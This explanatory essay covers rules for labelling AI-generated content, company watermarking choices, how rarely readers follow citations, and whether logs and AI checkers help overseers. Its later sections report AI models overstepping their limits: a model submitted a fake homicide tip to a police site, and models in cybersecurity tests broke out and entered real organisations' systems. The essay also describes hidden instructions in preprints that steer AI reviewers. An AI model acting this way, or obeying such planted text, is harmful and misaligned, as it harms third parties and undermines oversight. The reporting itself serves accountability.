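Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which has one section for providers and another for deployers. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission says that if a company signs, enforcement will focus on whether it keeps to the code. According to the Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November. Of these, 103 signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google,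 Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers. Amazon, xAI and DeepSeek are not on the list, but the Act still applies to any of their systems on the EU market.

US federal law does not require AI output to be watermarked, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. California's AI Transparency Act applies to AI providers with more than a million monthly users. Each image, video or audio file their systems generate must carry hidden data that gives the company, the system, the time and a unique identifier. The law does not cover text. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment requires large platforms to show users whether a file has provenance data and bars them from knowingly removing it.

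China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require a noticeable label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. They also require file metadata with the provider's name or code and a number identifying the content. Platforms must look for this metadata and tell users when they find it. If a platform finds no metadata but detects signs of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI content.

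| | EU, Article 50 | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers text | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the hidden mark must show | That AI generated or altered the content | Company, system, time and a unique identifier | Provider and content number |
| Duty on platforms that host other people's posts | None | Show provenance data and keep it, from 2027 | Check for marks and add labels |
| Requires a link from a claim to its source | No | No | No |

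California's and China's platform rules are the closest of these to Certificate Transparency, because they apply where content reaches its audience. They may do more to preserve manifests than any improvement to the format. If developers stored the unique identifiers, an overseer could also use one to find the session's log, which isn't possible with Claude's watermark.

### How companies and customers responded

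The same European duty has produced quite different defaults for text:

| Company | Its own app | Access for other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | On worldwide | On worldwide |
| OpenAI | Being introduced in the EU | Off unless the developer asks for it |
| Mistral | On | Off unless the developer asks for it |

Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit the marks to one region. Customers cannot turn the marks off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The firm also notes that Anthropic disclosed the change by updating a help page, and takes this as a sign that the company was complying with a law more than launching a feature.

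Some customers were angry about the watermark. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* summarises a 14 August report by *Business Insider*, which found dozens of posts from people who said they had cancelled and interviewed four of them. One had cancelled a plan that starts at $100 a month. Gizmodo adds that some users admitted they did not want their use of AI detected by clients or teachers who expected human work.

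Others worried about marks on text that Claude had only tidied, such as the press releases Axios mentioned. Some critics also expected the marks to make the text worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the code exempts.

Anthropic told *Business Insider* that cancellations had not risen overall. That is mildly reassuring for other developers, but the report appeared only days after the news spread, and monthly subscribers may take longer to leave.

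OpenAI announced its own text watermark on 5 October. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company called watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" and described a phased approach in which researchers get access to the detector first. The watermark covers eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU, and the editing guide company Vappingo notes that OpenAI has announced no worldwide default. A company that wanted its customers everywhere to be able to identify AI text would probably apply the watermark outside the EU too.

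Mistral released its marks on 2 December, the day the transition period ended. They are always on in its app, Vibe, but off by default for developers who build on its models, because some may want a different marking system, according to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*. This is a fair reason, and a developer that sells its own AI system in the EU has a duty to mark the output. But a developer that serves only customers outside the EU may have no such duty, and can avoid marks by keeping the default. Mistral also offers a public page for checking its marks, which Anthropic does not yet do for text.

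### Whether any law requires a source trail

An assistant could comply with every rule in the table without ever naming the drug trial. Laws on training data require slightly more disclosure, but only about whole datasets. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners. xAI challenged even this requirement, suing in December 2025 on the grounds that the law would force it to give up trade secrets.

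The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closer, because they require these systems to log events automatically so that people can trace how they worked. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by comparing faces on camera with a police database, the log must include the database searched and the input that produced a match. This provides a source trail for one kind of claim, that a particular person is the wanted man. But the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, according to Uuk, and an ordinary AI research assistant would probably fall outside them.

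Buyers could demand traceable sources without waiting for a law. A hospital group could buy only assistants that link each medical claim to a source passage and keep their logs for five years. If the group were large enough, developers would have the same kind of reason to comply that certificate authorities had in 2018.

However, the hospital would have more trouble than Chrome checking what it received. Chrome only has to verify a few signatures. The hospital's software could confirm just as quickly that every claim had a link, but judging whether the trial supports the claim takes a reader or an error-prone model. A developer paid for complete links might attach a plausible paper to every sentence, including those the model wrote from memory. To discourage that, the hospital would have to check whether the sources support a random sample of the claims and make the developer pay for any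 unsupported ones.

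## Whether readers and overseers follow the trail

The hospital group's spot checks would depend on someone opening the sources and comparing them with the claims. Readers rarely do this without being asked, at least when they search the Web.

### How often readers click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults who agreed to share them. They made nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, and about 18% of those searches produced an AI summary, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports that people clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits with a summary, and on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits and 15% of visits without a summary. The 1% comes to about 125 clicks in the whole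 sample.

The comparison between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries make people click less, because the searches where Google shows a summary tend to involve different kinds of questions from the searches where it doesn't. The 1% figure is also an average that includes many low-stakes searches, and a doctor reading about a drug might click more often.

People say they click far more than this. In a 2025 survey of six countries by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, about a third of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources. The survey covered more countries and products than Pew did, but I doubt that explains most of the gap, and browsing records are better evidence of what people do than their own reports.

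Even if only 1% of readers open a source, that could be useful for an answer that many people see. If a million people read a false summary, 10,000 of them might open a source, and one good complaint could get the summary corrected. The research assistant's report on the drug has one reader, so most of the time nobody would check it.

### Citations that raise trust in wrong answers

Citations can affect what people believe even if nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

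In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomised experiment with a sample representative of the US population, Li and Aral found that links and citations increased trust in AI search results even when they were wrong or invented. This suggests that requiring citations may not make readers more careful. Padding an answer with plausible papers would increase trust immediately, and few readers would find out.

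Content Credentials have a different problem, which is that people can misread them. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the US and UK social media posts with and without provenance information. The information often made people doubt deceptive images, particularly when it revealed that someone had combined several pictures. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest images, because they confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture. This could happen a lot, since platforms and editing software often damage records.

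People who check images for provenance credentials mostly find none. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports a tally by the Japanese company Uravation of 31,734 checks in its AI image checker. Only 5.8% of the images had C2PA data, and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, photography or editing. Among images with a record of AI generation, only 39.9% scored 70 or more when the checker judged from appearance how likely they were to be AI-generated. A record can therefore identify AI-generated images that a detector would miss from appearance alone. The tally comes from a vendor, and its users chose which images to check, so the percentages are weak evidence about images in general.

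### A broadcaster in wartime

Fabricated footage is part of the war in Ukraine, so the country's public broadcaster, Suspilne, has more reason than most to want its audience to look at credentials. It introduced a beta version of C2PA on its website in July 2026, starting with photographs. Readers can open a "cr" mark on a picture to see who published it and what changes the publisher made. According to Suspilne, BBC Media Action paid for two cameras that sign photographs and for services to transfer and process the files. The certificate company SSL.com supplied free certificates, including one that identifies Suspilne as the publisher.

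CEETV's *BBC* (2026) describes the mark as a "nutrition label". Like a nutrition label, the mark helps only people who read it. Suspilne's announcement covers the cameras, certificates and workflow but gives no figures for how many readers open the mark. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, a review by the standard's promoters, counts more than 6,000 members and lists new devices but also gives no data on readers.

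The project also reflects a change in what people expect from C2PA. Kodera (小寺, 2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, writes that its supporters once hoped it would expose fakes, but the task now is to sign genuine footage. Most specialist news-editing software doesn't support the standard yet, and broadcasters also need support in their video servers and encoders. Suspilne has two signing cameras, so it can sign only some of its own photographs.

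### Experts who cite retracted papers

Even researchers, who should be much better than the public at following sources, often miss retractions. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Some citing authors had probably finished writing before the notice appeared, but that can't explain citations made many years later.

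In 2008 the journal *Chest* retracted a trial of a nutritional supplement for lung disease because its data were false. Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) examined 112 citations of the trial from the following 11 years and found that 107 did not mention the retraction. They also examined papers that cited the citing papers, and found 23 places where the false result might have spread.

Publicizing a retraction helps less than one would expect. In June 2020, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted two Covid-19 papers based on data from a company called Surgisphere, and newspapers around the world covered the retractions. *Science* later looked at 200 articles that cited the two papers and found that more than half used them without noting the retractions.

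These authors may not have known about the retractions. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested what happens when someone tells authors. They found 88 systematic reviews and guidelines that cited 27 retracted clinical trials, and judged that 45 of them would probably reach different findings without those trials. They emailed the authors up to three times, sometimes copying in coauthors or the editor. About half replied. A year later, only nine of the 88 publications had issued a notice.

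This is the closest thing to a real test of Xanadu's link detector, and the result is discouraging. The researchers followed the reverse links by hand and emailed warnings to authors, but readers were notified for only about 10% of the publications. Authors were equally likely to act whether or not the retracted trials changed the findings. They gain little by correcting an old review, and the emails did not go to the doctors who rely on it. A system that warned readers directly, as Xanadu would have done, might work better.

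Reference managers, the programs researchers use to store papers and format citations, can warn an author about a retraction before publication, when removing the citation takes a few seconds. Since 2019, Zotero has checked its users' libraries against Retraction Watch's database, flagging retracted papers and warning users who try to cite one. There is little evidence on how many citations the warning has prevented, and a simple before-and-after comparison would also pick up the effect of publishers' own checks. Zotero could not have helped the colleague with the briefing, who pasted a sentence and never stored the paper.

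### The false tip in Philadelphia

Overseers have a professional duty to look at records, but they first need to know there is something to look for. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Viviani (2026), in *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, the model filled in the tip form, posing as a person who might have information about a case.

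The police learned of the false tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

The website had a record of the tip but no sign that a model had written it. Anthropic evidently had a record of the run, since it could describe the task, but nobody had noticed what the model did. Neither record was much use alone, and only Anthropic could connect them. Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police, and says it notified each government agency involved in the cases it found.

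A text watermark would probably have changed nothing, because in July Anthropic had not yet begun its worldwide marking. The kind of identifier Chan and colleagues propose would have been more useful. If the model's browser had sent a signed ID with the form, the site could have rejected the tip at once or asked Anthropic about it that week.

The site should still not discard every tip with an AI mark. A witness might use Claude to translate a true account into English, and a text watermark can't distinguish her message from an invented one. To justify discarding a tip, the ID would have to show that the model acted without a user.

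### Logs that settled a question

The run logs from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests contained enough information to establish what had happened, but only once someone read them. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test, Anthropic began searching 141,006 runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. It also acknowledges that Anthropic and its testing partner could have reviewed their logs more thoroughly.

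The first search missed a set of runs. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later, much wider search. A scan looked for signs such as web addresses in about 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

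I think this is good evidence for keeping logs but rather poor evidence that companies will read them promptly. The January log went unread for about seven months. Preparing to show the transcripts to an outsider brought the fourth incident to light, which suggests that regular outside reviews can help even before the outsider reads anything.

Outsiders without access can only ask questions. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked again whether anyone had collected network logs of the tests and who was responsible for reviewing them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was better placed because it ran its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, and it reported the model's unsanctioned actions itself in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later analysed the transcripts, which showed such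 actions in nine of 43 runs.

These logs were all used to find out what a model did, but Surgisphere is a better example of tracing where a claim came from. *The Guardian* noticed that the *Lancet* paper's data included 73 deaths in Australia by a date when official figures showed only 67. Independent reviewers then asked for the full dataset, Surgisphere refused, and three of the paper's authors retracted it 13 days after publication. The company's refusal was enough for a retraction, even though the reviewers never established what was in the database.

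### Whether AI can read the trail instead

If people won't follow source trails, AI checkers might, and they can read far more than people can. In Anthropic's search, a person would have needed about 380 working years to spend five minutes on each of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

Having a model check citations also costs very little. At $3 per million tokens, a model could read 40 cited papers of 10,000 tokens each for $1.20, while a person who took ten minutes per citation would need nearly seven hours. Smaller models cost even less. In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett trained one that roughly matched GPT-4 at judging whether a document supports a sentence, for a four-hundredth of the cost.

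Accuracy is the weak point. Both of those models were right about 75% of the time, giving equal weight to supported and unsupported sentences. They are old, but even the best judge in the harder 2026 test of citation verifiers made many mistakes. Suppose six of the 40 citations are bad, and a checker catches 75% of bad citations but also flags 25% of good ones. On average it would flag 13 citations, only four or five of them bad. An overseer could read 13 papers instead of 40, but she would miss one or two bad citations.

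A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice test, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

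Suppose the assistant gets 10% of its claims wrong and the checker catches 90% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of all claims are wrong and get through. If the checker instead shares the misreading behind half of the assistant's errors, it misses all of those and catches 90% of the rest, so the figure rises to 5.5%. A shared error is likely with the famous drug trial, because both models may rely on the 30% figure from their training data instead of reading the table carefully.

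Authors can also hide text in their papers to influence AI checkers. In July 2025, *Nikkei* found 17 preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A drug company could hide a similar instruction in a paper, and a model that follows it would approve citations that a human reader would reject.

For these reasons, I would trust AI checkers most on questions that need the least judgement. Checking the trial's DOI against a list of retractions doesn't require a language model, so the lookup can't make the same mistakes as the assistant.
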